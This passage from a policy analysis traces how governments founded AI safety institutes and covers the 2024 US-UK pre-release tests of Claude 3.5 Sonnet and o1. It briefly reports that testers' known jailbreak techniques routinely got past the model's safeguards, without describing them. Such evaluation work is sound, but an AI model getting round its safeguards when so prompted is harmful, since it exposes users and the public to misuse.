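In August 2024 the American institute announced its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute would receive major new models before and after their release and work with each company on ways to evaluate and reduce risks, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) by the American National Standards Institute, a private body that coordinates standards. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the work with the Americans would build on the earlier British test, as quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Clark had less reason than Donelan to flatter the British, and he had direct knowledge of the British test, so his remark is better evidence of British influence than anything ministers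 said at the founding, although it concerns how the American institute worked, not why it was created.

### The joint tests of late 2024

The institutes first jointly tested an unreleased model in the autumn of 2024, when Anthropic gave both of them the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This went beyond the memorandum, which had mentioned only a public model. According to their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), staff ran early versions of the tests on a small set of tasks, looked for faults that might hold the model back, and corrected the instructions or the software. They then ran the full set and gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release on 22 October.

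In many tests the model worked as an agent, using software tools and taking many steps towards a goal. At each step, the testers' software sent the model the task description and a record of everything it had done so far. The model then proposed an action, which the software carried out in an isolated computer environment. The testers also ran three older models for comparison.

The exercise was only loosely joint. Each institute ran its own tests, and MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) described it as parallel testing. Both institutes examined the model's abilities in biology, cyber-attack and software development, as well as its safeguards. Only the US institute published its biology findings. The model mostly did significantly worse than human experts on multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, but it exceeded them on questions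 about DNA and protein sequences when testers gave it software for analysing those sequences. Both institutes found that known techniques for getting round the safeguards routinely worked.

In December they published a second evaluation, of OpenAI's o1, which covered the same areas except safeguards. Specialists from the National Security Agency and other American agencies helped with the US tests. The table gives the main scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024).

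| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: apprentice-level cyber challenges | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

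The two institutes ranked the models differently on cyber-attack tasks both times. The US institute placed the upgraded Claude slightly below its best rival, while the UK institute placed it above. With o1 the positions were reversed. Some of these gaps are tiny, since the difference between 32.5 and 35 per cent on 40 challenges is one challenge. At 45 per cent, the standard error (how far the score might shift with a different selection of tasks) is about eight percentage points if each challenge counts as either solved or unsolved.

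The comparison models' scores also changed between the two exercises. The upgraded Claude scored 57 per cent on the American machine-learning test in the first exercise. It was also one of the comparison models for o1 in the second, but the best score among them was only 49 per cent. On the British reasoning tests, the best score among the same four models rose from 47 to 58 per cent. If the institutes ran every comparison model on every test, then changes in the setup, or chance, shifted a model's score by about as much as the gap between rival models. The institutes called the findings preliminary and warned that small differences might mean nothing.

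The tests are evidence that the two institutes had a working relationship and that the American one was doing substantive work within a year. They are weaker evidence that either changed its methods because of the other. According to the technical report, staff worked together on methods and interpretation, but each institute still used its own collection of cyber challenges in December. The timing is also mixed evidence on diffusion. The institutes published the Claude results on 19 November, the day before the Network's first meeting opened in San Francisco, where the hosts could show them to other governments. They published the o1 results in mid-December, about two weeks after the model's release, when no such meeting was near.

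### What to share with other governments

Once other governments had institutes, the British and Americans had to decide how much information to share with them. Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, argued in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) that they should share some kinds of information by default, withhold others, and judge the rest case by case. Thurnherr proposed asking whether each item contains a company's proprietary information and whether a leak would help someone build more capable systems or misuse existing ones.

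Lessons about how to build an institute, evaluation standards and the British institute's testing software are the easiest to justify sharing through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Detailed test methods and test results for models already on the market are less clear-cut, because they help other institutes but could also guide someone looking for a model's dangerous abilities. Pre-release results and access to unreleased models should normally stay out of the Network, though pairs of trusted allies might share them. The US and British institutes did something close to this in 2024. They published scores after release, but the British institute withheld its biology findings and used mostly private cyber challenges.

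The main argument for caution about sharing is that institutes without legal powers depend on companies' willingness to cooperate. A company may stop handing over models if its secrets are shared with a dozen ministries. But Thurnherr expects sharing to build trust and spare other institutes from repeating the same work. CSIS argues that the US gains by helping to shape the Network's practices, since they would mostly affect American companies. Thurnherr also sees a danger in sharing too much, because institutes that all use the same methods may all make the same mistakes. The difference between the British and American cyber scores supports that concern, since a single shared set of challenges would have concealed the difference.

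Thurnherr's proposal rests on reasoning about incentives, and its categories are broad, as the author acknowledges. But if the institutes follow it, a government that wants its own institute can easily learn how to recruit staff and which software to use. Learning what the testers found before a release and whether the developer acted on it will be much harder, and the government would need that evidence to judge whether an institute is worth having.

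## How Japan, Singapore and Korea placed institutes inside existing agencies

By the end of 2024, Japan, Singapore and South Korea had all set up AI safety institutes using existing organisations. Japan opened a secretariat inside an agency that promotes information technology, Singapore designated a university research centre as its institute, and Korea added a unit to a national laboratory. None of the companies that had promised the British taskforce early access to their models came from these countries, so officials there had less chance of testing the most advanced models before release and more reason to care about the systems that local firms build with them.

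### Japan

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced a Japanese institute in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit, and it opened on 14 February 2024. The opening date appears in the founding release, *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), and in slides the institute prepared that June (J-AISI, 2024). *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a survey by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, gives 4 February, which is probably a misprint.

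The government had only about two months between the announcement and the opening, so it needed a host that was ready. It chose the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency that works on computer security and digital skills. The institute is a secretariat within the IPA and has no separate legal identity. A council led by the Cabinet Office sets government policy for it, and a steering committee chaired by the director decides on its projects. METI's release listed nine ministries and agencies and four technical organisations as taking part. By July 2026, the ministries responsible for health, agriculture and transport had joined, along with RIKEN, a national research institute, bringing the totals to twelve and five.

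Akiko Murakami has directed the institute from the start. She worked at IBM Japan from 1999 and moved to the insurer Sompo Japan in 2021, where she became chief data officer. The institute's July 2026 slides still list her posts at Sompo Japan as current, so she apparently holds both jobs.

METI explained the launch by "growing international interests about the AI safety" and mentioned no particular danger in Japan. It gave the institute three tasks it called provisional: research on standards for evaluating AI safety, work on evaluation methods, and cooperation with similar institutes abroad. The release refers to the American and British institutes twice, both times as partners. It cites no findings from either, and the British one had been open for only three months. The release fits emulation or summit coordination better than learning, and it fits poorly with a purely domestic reaction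 to ChatGPT.

The institute has since changed its account of its origins. Its June 2024 slides list the Bletchley summit among the events that led to its founding. A year later, J-AISI (2025) still described the institute as following both that summit and the Hiroshima AI Process, the talks on principles for advanced AI that Japan launched in 2023 as chair of the G7. The July 2026 version, J-AISI (2026), mentions only the Hiroshima process and drops the summit from its timeline. Staff may have cut the summit to make room for newer events, but Japan also gains from tracing the institute to a process that it led. Anyone who consulted only the latest slides would underestimate the British influence.

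Some of the institute's early work started before it opened. According to J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025), Japanese officials began in January 2024 to compare their guidelines for businesses that use AI with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, matching terms and concepts. The institute published the results in April and September. It used them in two guides, also published in September, on what companies should check when evaluating an AI system and how to carry out red-teaming. It also translated the American framework and checked the wording with the US government. Its early technical borrowing therefore came largely from an American guide older than either country's institute, and much less from the British programme of testing frontier models.

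The institute also defines safety more broadly than the British founders did. Its definition covers fairness, privacy, security and transparency, and it aims to promote innovation as well as reduce risks. It helps run the study group that updates the government's AI guidelines for business, and it has set up working groups with companies on healthcare and robotics.

J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (March 2026) calls the institute a "virtual organization" and describes problems with this arrangement. The participating bodies have different rules for handling information, the many layers of oversight make it hard to respond quickly, and limits on civil servants' pay make recruitment harder. Two years after its founding, the institute still listed the ability to carry out its own evaluations as something to build.

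Japan's AI law, in full effect since September 2025, gave the institute more to do without making it a regulator. The law mainly promotes the use of AI, but it also lets the government investigate harms and advise companies. The institute planned to give technical support to these investigations. In December 2025 the Cabinet adopted a plan under the law that called for technical evaluation of AI models and for roughly doubling the institute's staff immediately.

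In June 2026 officials drafted a revision of the plan that would have the institute test the cyber abilities of AI models and seek access to the newest ones through developers and foreign governments, according to Asia Today's *日정부, AI 사이버공격 대비 강화…외국정부와 최신모델 평가 협력*, a Korean news report. The Cabinet approved the revision on 14 July. Nation Thailand's *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan* linked the accelerated review to rapid innovation, including Anthropic's introduction of Claude Mythos.

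Japan's government now wants stronger powers. On 18 November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group published an outline for amending the AI law. Under the outline, providers of the most capable AI services would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. The group notes that some companies had not cooperated with earlier government investigations. Companies would be punished only for ignoring a demand for information or an order. The group's draft a week earlier had contained four items. The outline added a fifth, a larger role for the country's AI safety institute, but did not specify how much larger, according to the 日本時事新聞 news report *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026).

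Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* reports that a government strategy panel presented an outline of the bill on 27 November, and that the government wants to finalise the bill soon and send it to parliament. Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026) says the institute could take on the technical investigations. It would then gather evidence for a government that can impose penalties, unlike the British institute at its founding. This possible role stems more from Japan's experience with uncooperative companies than from any foreign example.

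### Singapore

Singapore used an existing team for its institute. In 2022 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the digital sector, and the National Research Foundation gave S$50 million to a new Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The grant runs from 1 October 2022, according to the centre's *About Us*. The centre was to develop "trust technologies", such as tools for analysing data without exposing personal information, verifying digital identities and checking how AI systems perform. IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* presented the centre alongside A.I. Verify, a testing framework and toolkit that companies can use to show that they use AI responsibly. Singapore was therefore working on AI testing well before the Bletchley summit.

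On 22 May 2024, the second day of the Seoul summit, IMDA designated the centre as the country's AI safety institute. A factsheet by IMDA (2024) and NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024) both give this date. The centre kept its host, and Lam Kwok Yan, the NTU computer scientist who already led it, also became the institute's director. The relationship between the two is a little unclear, because the centre describes itself as housing the institute, while the institute describes the centre as the designated institute.

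According to the Digital Trust Centre, the new institute's mandate was to fill gaps in the global science of AI safety by drawing on Singapore's work in evaluation and testing. The institute was to bring together local researchers, collaborate with its foreign counterparts and give the government scientific advice. Its first areas of interest were testing, the safe design and deployment of models, content assurance (showing where and how AI has generated material), and governance. The mandate refers to other institutes only as a group and does not name the British or the American one, though Singapore, as one of the UK's first partners, certainly knew the British design.

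Araujo and colleagues wrote that Singapore had repurposed an existing body "in the model of first-wave AISIs", but found too little information to judge whether the centre had become similar to them. CFG was more positive. It traced Singapore's approach to a model developed in 2019 and noted that the country had already red-teamed a frontier AI model when most institutes had little public work to show. It argued that repurposed bodies need not start slowly, although institutes built from scratch generally seemed to move faster.

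Singapore AISI's description of its work has become more specific. In 2025 it said it would develop policies, drive technical work and build international partnerships. By August 2026, its *About Us* page emphasized driving the country's AI evaluation and testing, still in partnership with IMDA. The later wording is closer to the core task of the first-wave institutes, though a website is weak evidence of what researchers do.

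### Korea

In May 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol told the Seoul summit, which Korea hosted jointly with the UK, that his government would pursue an AI safety institute. The Ministry of Science and ICT opened it on 27 November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded laboratory. The Network had held its first meeting in San Francisco a week earlier, with Korea among its ten members. Korea therefore joined the group before its institute opened, as one would expect if the promise to the group came first.

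The Korean institute was a new unit with its own director, Kim Myung-joo, an information security professor from outside ETRI. Its job was to evaluate AI risks, study policy and develop safety technology. At the opening, Kim described it as a partner that would help Korean companies remove risks holding back their competitiveness, and said it was not a regulator. The British founders had also said their institute would not regulate, but Kim's emphasis on competitiveness is closer to Elizabeth Kelly's commercial argument for the American institute.

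The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month after the institute opened, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. One article gives the institute a basis in statute, something American companies asked Congress to give the US institute in 2024. The protection is limited because the article allows the science minister to run an AI safety institute but does not require it. The institute's work under the article includes analysing risks, developing evaluation criteria and methods, and cooperating internationally. The law also requires developers of the largest models to manage safety risks, and the ministry enforces these duties.

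The Korean institute held its first joint technical workshop with the Japanese institute on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 researchers and engineers taking part. The Korean side presented its policy research, its evaluation of models, and its red-teaming of multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*). The workshop was small, but it concerned methods and was not held alongside a summit, so it looks more like working contact than ceremony.

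### What the three copied and what they changed

| | Japan | Singapore | Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 14 February 2024 | 22 May 2024 | 27 November 2024 |
| Host | IPA, a public agency for information technology | Digital Trust Centre at NTU | ETRI, a government-funded laboratory |
| Form | New secretariat, overseen by many ministries | Existing centre with an added title | New unit |
| First director | Akiko Murakami, a data executive at an insurer | Lam Kwok Yan, already head of the centre | Kim Myung-joo, a professor from outside the host |
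| Stated foreign connection | British and American institutes as partners | Other institutes as a group | Commitment at the Seoul summit |
| Basis in late 2026 | Government plans, with a change to the AI law in preparation | Designation by IMDA | An article of the AI Basic Act |

The name is the clearest sign of borrowing. Japan's institute spells out the English words "safety institute" phonetically in its Japanese title, although Japanese has ordinary words for both. Korea translated the name, and its law uses a phrase closer to "AI safety research institute". All three governments adopted the English abbreviation AISI, joined the Network, and made evaluation central to the mandate.

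Japan, Singapore and Korea copied less of the British work on unreleased models. For two years the Japanese institute mostly advised companies on how to test their own systems, and Singapore's toolkit was meant for companies that wanted to check AI they were already using. This division of labour is sensible if most of a country's AI comes from abroad. A bank or hospital that adapts an American model can introduce faults that a test of the original would miss and that the developer's testers may never see.

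Japan and Singapore also added work on languages other than English. British and American testers had little reason to examine how models behave in Japanese, Malay or Korean, yet safeguards that work in English can fail in other languages. At the Network's first meeting, Japan and Singapore jointly led the session on multilingual evaluation. In the same month, Singapore ran a red-teaming challenge on multilingual and multicultural AI, in which Japanese institutions took part. Emulation would not predict this work, because there was no respected example to copy.

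Learning, in the strict sense, does not explain the differences either, because the parts that Japan left out had not failed. Japan's 2025 report mentioned the model testing in the UK and the US with interest. Japan seems to have left those parts out because it lacked the staff and access, and it is now trying to add them.

Each country chose its host according to national habit. Japan used an agency that several ministries could share, Singapore a publicly funded research centre, and Korea one of its large state laboratories. CFG counted Japan, the UK and the US among the countries that built an institute from the ground up, and only Singapore and the EU as having repurposed something that already existed. That is reasonable if the test is whether the team was new, but Japan and Korea are closer to Singapore in who controls the budget, premises and hiring rules. The institutes share a name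 and membership but differ in their arrangements, as one would expect from summit coordination, although copying the name alone could also have produced this pattern.

### Old work with a new title, or good use of available staff

A government that houses its institute in an existing agency may be giving a fashionable title to work its officials would have done anyway, as Meyer and Rowan's account of formal structures would suggest. Or it may have realised that it could not hire dozens of specialists within a few months, and given the job to people who already knew how to test software and write technical guidance. Ministers would describe both cases in much the same words, so their announcements cannot show which explanation is right.

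Comparing the host agency's work before and after the founding would be a more useful way to judge whether the institute added anything. If the same people carried on with the same projects, the new title changed little. New staff, new kinds of tests, and tasks the host had no earlier reason to take on would show that the institute added something. Later growth in spending would also suggest that it was more than a title.

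On this test, Singapore's institute comes closest to being a new title for old work. The centre, its director, its grant and the A.I. Verify toolkit all predate the designation, and CFG could not establish how much of the grant remained. However, some of the old work was AI testing, so the title was partly accurate from the start. CFG also mentions red-teaming of a frontier model, which is the kind of work one would hope to see from a government using experienced staff. The number of the centre's researchers who moved to AI safety after May 2024 would be better evidence of how much the work changed than any statement of its mission.

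Japan's record is mixed. The ministries wrote the guidelines for business by merging older ones, and officials began comparing them with the American framework before the institute opened. Kishida had announced the institute a month before that comparison began, so officials may have started it because they knew an institute was coming. The guides to evaluation and red-teaming came after the institute opened, and it released a free testing tool in September 2025. But the staff numbered about 30, including part-timers, in both January 2025 and March 2026, although the Cabinet had called for an immediate doubling three months before the second count. Japan's financial year begins in April, so the money may not have arrived yet.

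The decision to expand the institute is the best evidence that the Japanese government wanted more than an institute in name. It is also evidence that the first version was too small for its mission. The decision came in December 2025, four months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, so that model could explain the greater urgency of the July revision but not the original decision. Using an existing agency let Japan open the institute quickly, but it also led to the layered oversight and incompatible information rules that the institute has complained about.

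Korea's institute was less obviously a relabelling, because it had a new unit and an outside director from the first day. Legislators voted for the AI Basic Act when the institute was a month old and had no results, so the vote shows only that they supported the idea of an institute. ETRI's records would show whether the unit's first researchers were new recruits or engineers transferred from other projects, and whether any transferred engineers kept their old duties.

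## The EU AI Office, Canada and France

Japan, Singapore and Korea set up their institutes within existing agencies and laboratories, while the European Union, Canada and France combined the work of an AI safety institute with other tasks. The EU AI Office also enforces a law, Canada's institute distributes research money to universities, and France's answers to national security officials.

### The EU's plan for an AI Office

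The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021. The law sets duties for companies according to how risky their AI systems are. Its first draft did not include an AI Office. Waem and Demircan (2023), in *A Deeper Look into the EU AI Act Trilogues*, note that the draft provided only for a consultative European AI Board and set no specific obligations for general-purpose systems. National authorities would have done most of the enforcement.

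The Office was the European Parliament's idea. Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two members leading the work on the law, wanted it to replace the Board. According to PYMNTS's *MEPs Push for New Office to Enforce the EU's AI Rulebook*, it would have been close to a new EU agency, with its own staff, funding and legal personality. It would have had three months to issue a binding decision when national authorities disagreed about who should handle a case. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28. Its summary of that position, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists tasks for the Office such as advising national authorities, mediating between them and coordinating joint investigations. None involves testing a model, though Waem and Demircan report that Parliament particularly wanted the Office to monitor foundation models.

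These tasks address a problem specific to a union of states, which has to divide enforcement between a central body and national authorities. The Commission enforces much of the EU's competition law itself, while national authorities enforce nearly all of its data protection law, and negotiators wanted to learn from both. Tudorache argued that no member state could handle the big companies alone. Parliament voted four days before the British taskforce had a chair and more than four months before Sunak announced an institute, so the idea of a central European office cannot have come from the British institute.

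### From Bletchley to the founding decision

At the Bletchley summit on 2 November 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the planned Office could oversee the most advanced models and would enforce common rules for them in all 27 member states. She also wanted it to cooperate with "similar entities", including the "newly formed" British and American institutes (von der Leyen, *Remarks of President von der Leyen*, 2023). She and Sunak met that morning and discussed working together on frontier AI, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2023).

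The Commission established the Office on 24 January 2024. The reasons given in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) closely follow von der Leyen's Bletchley speech. She had spoken of oversight, the scientific community, "investigation and testing", enforcement and a "global vocation". The decision lists the same items in the same order and repeats the last phrase exactly. Either the speech shaped the decision or the same officials drafted both. In both cases, the summit gave the Commission an audience for a plan that EU legislators were already negotiating.

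The decision does not mention Bletchley or any safety institute. The only international texts it cites as examples are the G7's code of conduct and guiding principles for developers of advanced AI. The omission is only weak evidence that the Commission ignored the British example, because the G7 texts contained principles the Office could help carry out and the Bletchley summit had produced nothing comparable.

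The European Parliament wanted an independent body, but the Commission placed the AI Office inside its department for digital policy and at first moved people and money from elsewhere to run it. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the AI Act defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission. Araujo and colleagues date the Office's launch to after the law's enactment, but the Commission set it up before the law was adopted, citing urgency.

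### A regulator in a network of institutes

The Office's first listed task in January 2024 was to develop tools, methods and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose models, especially very large ones that pose systemic risks. The Commission later named chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and cyber-attacks among those risks. The first British evaluations covered many of the same subjects.

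CFG argued in 2024 that the Office was not an AI safety institute. It said the Commission gave the Office an institute's duties only when governments announced the Network at the Seoul summit in May 2024. That is only partly right, because the January decision had already given the Office the duty to evaluate models. The summit added the job of representing the EU among the institutes. CFG's criticism of the Office's staffing is more convincing. More than 100 days after its launch in late May, the Office still had no head for its AI safety unit and no chief scientist, while the American institute had hired Paul Christiano within 74 days to lead its safety work.

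The Network could include a regulator because its founders never agreed on what an institute must be. CFG notes that the Seoul agreement let each member decide how its institute should work. Ten countries and the EU backed the agreement, and the EU had no other body with a mandate to test general-purpose models. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the AI policy website of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, describes the Office's safety unit as doing work similar to an institute's, alongside the Office's main job as a regulator. Araujo and colleagues also point to the Office's direct technical contacts with other institutes, including a dialogue with the US institute in July 2024.

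The essay warns that differences in legal mandate can make it harder for institutes to share information. A company may hesitate to let British staff test an unreleased model if the results could reach officials who can fine it. But the Office depends less on companies' goodwill, because the law entitles it to information and access that the British and American institutes have to negotiate.

The Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Developers' duties under the law began a year earlier, and the European Commission says the Office held technical discussions with them during that year about assessing and reducing risks. The Office can demand documents, obtain models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI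 Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can also cut a company off from the EU market, as McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set covered the safety and security of models, including whether outside experts had evaluated them. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Office may evaluate a model itself. British staff test models to find out what they can do, whereas the Office can test them to establish whether a company has broken the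 law.

The Office also has duties that would not fit the British institute's role. In December 2026 it began helping national authorities enforce a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

### Whether the EU case is diffusion

The European Parliament voted for a central body to enforce the EU's AI law before either the British or the American institute existed. Without those institutes, the EU would still have had the law and very probably such a body, so the Office as a whole is hard to attribute to diffusion.

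The origin of the duty to test models is less clear. It cannot be the 2021 proposal, which had no specific rules for general-purpose systems. Parliament added such rules in the spring of 2023, after ChatGPT made legislators aware of the gap, so this looks like a response to a common shock. By mid-November negotiators were discussing a proposal to require adversarial testing and audits of the most capable models. Waem and Demircan reported that people in Brussels expected Biden's executive order, issued two weeks earlier, to influence the final text because they wanted more consistency with the US. If a foreign government did affect the Office's testing duties, the US government is at least as likely to have done so as the British.

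Membership of the Network is the only part of the Office's role that other governments' institutes clearly brought about. The Commission needed a representative at the meetings, and the Office was the obvious choice. The EU case therefore shows governments coordinating on a role through summits, but it is not good evidence that the institutional form spread to Brussels. The Office owes its existence to European legislation, so treating it as an ordinary adopter would wrongly credit the British example.

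### Canada

On 7 April 2024 the Canadian government announced C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute, as part of a C$2.4 billion package for AI, most of it for computing power. The deputy prime minister presented the package in remarks on "securing Canada's AI advantage", so the government's public case was largely economic. The announcement came six days after the British and Americans had signed their memorandum and six weeks before the Seoul summit, so the Seoul agreement cannot explain the decision to found an institute. Canada was more plausibly emulating the British institute, which it had welcomed at its launch, than learning from it, since that institute still had few results to show.

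On 20 May, the day before the Seoul summit opened, Canada and the UK announced a partnership on the science of AI safety. They agreed to share expertise in testing and evaluation, create opportunities for staff to work in each other's institutes, and identify subjects for joint research. The OECD.AI essay compares the partnership to the UK's agreement with the US and adds that it covered sharing computing resources. Of these cases, the partnership text gives the clearest description of how one institute could pass a method to another. Visiting staff would bring some of the know-how with them, which matters because much practical knowledge in the field, such as how to tell a model's real failure from a fault in the test, is hard to write down.

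The Canadian institute did not yet exist when Araujo and colleagues listed its activities in October 2024. They had found no public updates from Canada, and they wrote "evaluations", citing the partnership text on the British government's website. For some months, outsiders learned what the Canadian institute would do mainly from this joint document with Britain. That is stronger evidence of British influence than a similar name would be, but the document records what the two governments intended. Only later changes in Canadian tests could confirm that Canada had adopted the British method.

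Knowledge had also moved from Canada to Britain through Yoshua Bengio, who had built his career in Montreal and sat on the British taskforce's advisory board. His case fits well with DiMaggio and Powell's argument that professionals carry ideas between organisations, which makes it harder to tell who copied whom. Canadian researchers could have persuaded their own government that it needed an institute without any minister studying the British one.

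The Canadian government launched its institute on 12 November 2024, eight days before the Network's first meeting opened in San Francisco. Much of the research runs through two existing organisations. CIFAR, a research charity that already managed Canada's national AI strategy, supports projects proposed by academics, while the National Research Council, the government's main research organisation, carries out work that the government chooses. Britain had instead hired researchers into a single team with access to unreleased models. Canada kept the British name and general purpose but organised the work the way it already organised AI research. The funding shows that the government had decided to create the institute well before November, so the San Francisco meeting probably affected at most the launch date.

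Canada had also planned a regulator, but the 2022 bill that would have created an AI and data commissioner lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister prorogued Parliament. That left Canada with only its safety institute, whereas the EU passed its legislation and developed its testing work inside the regulator.

### France

France began with an AI evaluation centre, which CFG dates to 1 July 2024. CFG names its two partners as Inria, the national institute for computer science, and the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), the national laboratory for metrology and testing. The centre was to develop new evaluations, provide the equipment for running them and organise a recurring evaluation campaign. Araujo and colleagues thought it resembled the first institutes in its focus on evaluation, but put it in a possible new category because France gave innovation more weight.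 The French government had already replaced "safety" with "action" in the name of its forthcoming summit.

On 31 January 2025, ten days before that summit opened in Paris, the French government announced INESIA, the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of Artificial Intelligence. It brought together Inria, LNE, the national cybersecurity agency and a government team that analyses digital platforms. It is steered by the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, and the economy ministry's department for business. Its three areas of work were risks to national security, support for AI regulation, and the performance and reliability of models.

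The French institute's name puts evaluation first, the activity that the institutes most obviously share. Its other main word, *sécurité*, can mean either safety or security, and Canada's institute uses it for "safety" in its own French title. The government's choice of a defence secretariat to lead the work is better evidence than this word that it saw advanced AI partly as a security matter. French officials also did not use the abbreviation AISI, which Japan, Singapore and Korea had all adopted.

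INESIA is not a separate legal entity, so its members have to employ researchers and sign contracts for it. The British institute has no separate legal personality either, since it is part of a ministry, but its director has had a dedicated team and budget. INESIA, by contrast, has to persuade four organisations with their own priorities to spend time on shared work, much as the Japanese institute has to deal with many ministries.

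Meyer and Rowan's theory would suggest that France wanted a presentable institute in time for its summit. The date supports this, as does the ease of putting a common name on existing bodies. However, Inria and LNE had started working together on evaluation seven months earlier, so there was real work behind the name. The summit probably explains the institute's title and timing, and French administrative habits probably explain its form.

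### The reasons in the founding texts

The three governments gave different reasons, and none cited a result from a British or American test, which counts against learning as an explanation. The Commission wrote about risks and benefits in the EU and about a law it would soon have to enforce, which fits a common shock working through domestic legislation. Canada's April announcement fits economic competition better than any other institute's founding text discussed so far. The speech doesn't reveal British influence, but the partnership six weeks later points to such influence on what the institute would do.

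Unlike Britain, France is an EU member and must help enforce the AI Act, so its national authorities need people who can check whether products comply. INESIA's work on regulation would have been useful even without a summit. But the Act did not require France to create a national institute, and a metrology laboratory and a cybersecurity agency could have cooperated without a new name. The name was probably more useful for dealing with foreign institutes, which needed a single counterpart in Paris.

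## India, Kenya, Australia and Germany

Governments that founded institutes in 2025 or 2026 could see what the earlier ones had managed to do. The British and American institutes had published tests of unreleased models, and companies had shown how far they would cooperate without a legal duty. If governments learn from one another's results, evidence of it is most likely to be found among these later entrants. Changing a feature because of how it worked abroad would show learning, whereas welcoming cooperation with London or Washington may only be a courtesy.

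### India

The Indian government announced its institute in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, as a hub with university partners. This is closer to Canada's arrangement, where academics do much of the research, than to Britain's, which is a single team inside a ministry. The similarity is weak evidence that India copied Canada, because any government that wants to draw on university researchers has reason to build a hub, and the Canadian institute was then two months old and had no record to learn from.

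India hosted the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, and used it to move the discussion away from safety, the concern that had led to the institutes' creation. According to ISAS (2026), a research institute at the National University of Singapore, the government wanted to replace a narrow focus on "AI safety" with one on development and deployment. It was adding about 20,000 graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models, to an existing 38,000, and presented this as a way to widen access. Open's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Highlights Multilingual AI and Data Centre Push at Impact Summit* reports that 118 countries attended and lists a set of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments among the summit's results. Brookings, an American research organisation, links the change of subject to a common fear outside the richest countries that economic and regulatory barriers or unsuitable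 systems will shut them out of AI.

An institute that served these priorities would probably spend more time on whether AI works in Indian languages and public services than on what an unreleased American model could do to a computer network. That would be a real departure from the British design, but it would follow from India's needs, and Indian officials could have chosen it without any evidence about how the British tests had turned out.

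### Kenya

Kenya has belonged to the Network since its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. Philip Thigo, the government's special envoy for technology, represented the country, which was the only African member, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) lists Kenya among the countries that have established an institute but does not describe Kenya's.

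Kenya probably had no AI safety institute when it joined the international network of institutes, and it probably still has none. The ministry for information and communications launched a national AI strategy in March 2025, according to *AI laws and regulation in Kenya*, a guide by the law firm CMS. Nearly a year later, the body meant to oversee the strategy was still a proposed task force with no timetable (International Science Council, 2026). Work on a national policy for AI and other emerging technologies began only in November 2025, at a workshop the ministry held with KICTANet, a Kenyan policy group, and UK International Development, the British government's aid programme (TechAfrica News, 2025). The drafting committee hoped to finish by June 2026, according to iAfrica.

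Kenya also seems to have no institute behind its seat, judging by who speaks for it on the subject. Emmanuel Kata, the ministry's secretary for cybersecurity, gave the keynote at the November workshop. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, again named him as the government's representative at an event on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment of the risks of general-purpose AI. A government with an institute would normally send its director to such an event. This isn't proof, because a small unit could exist inside the ministry without publicity.

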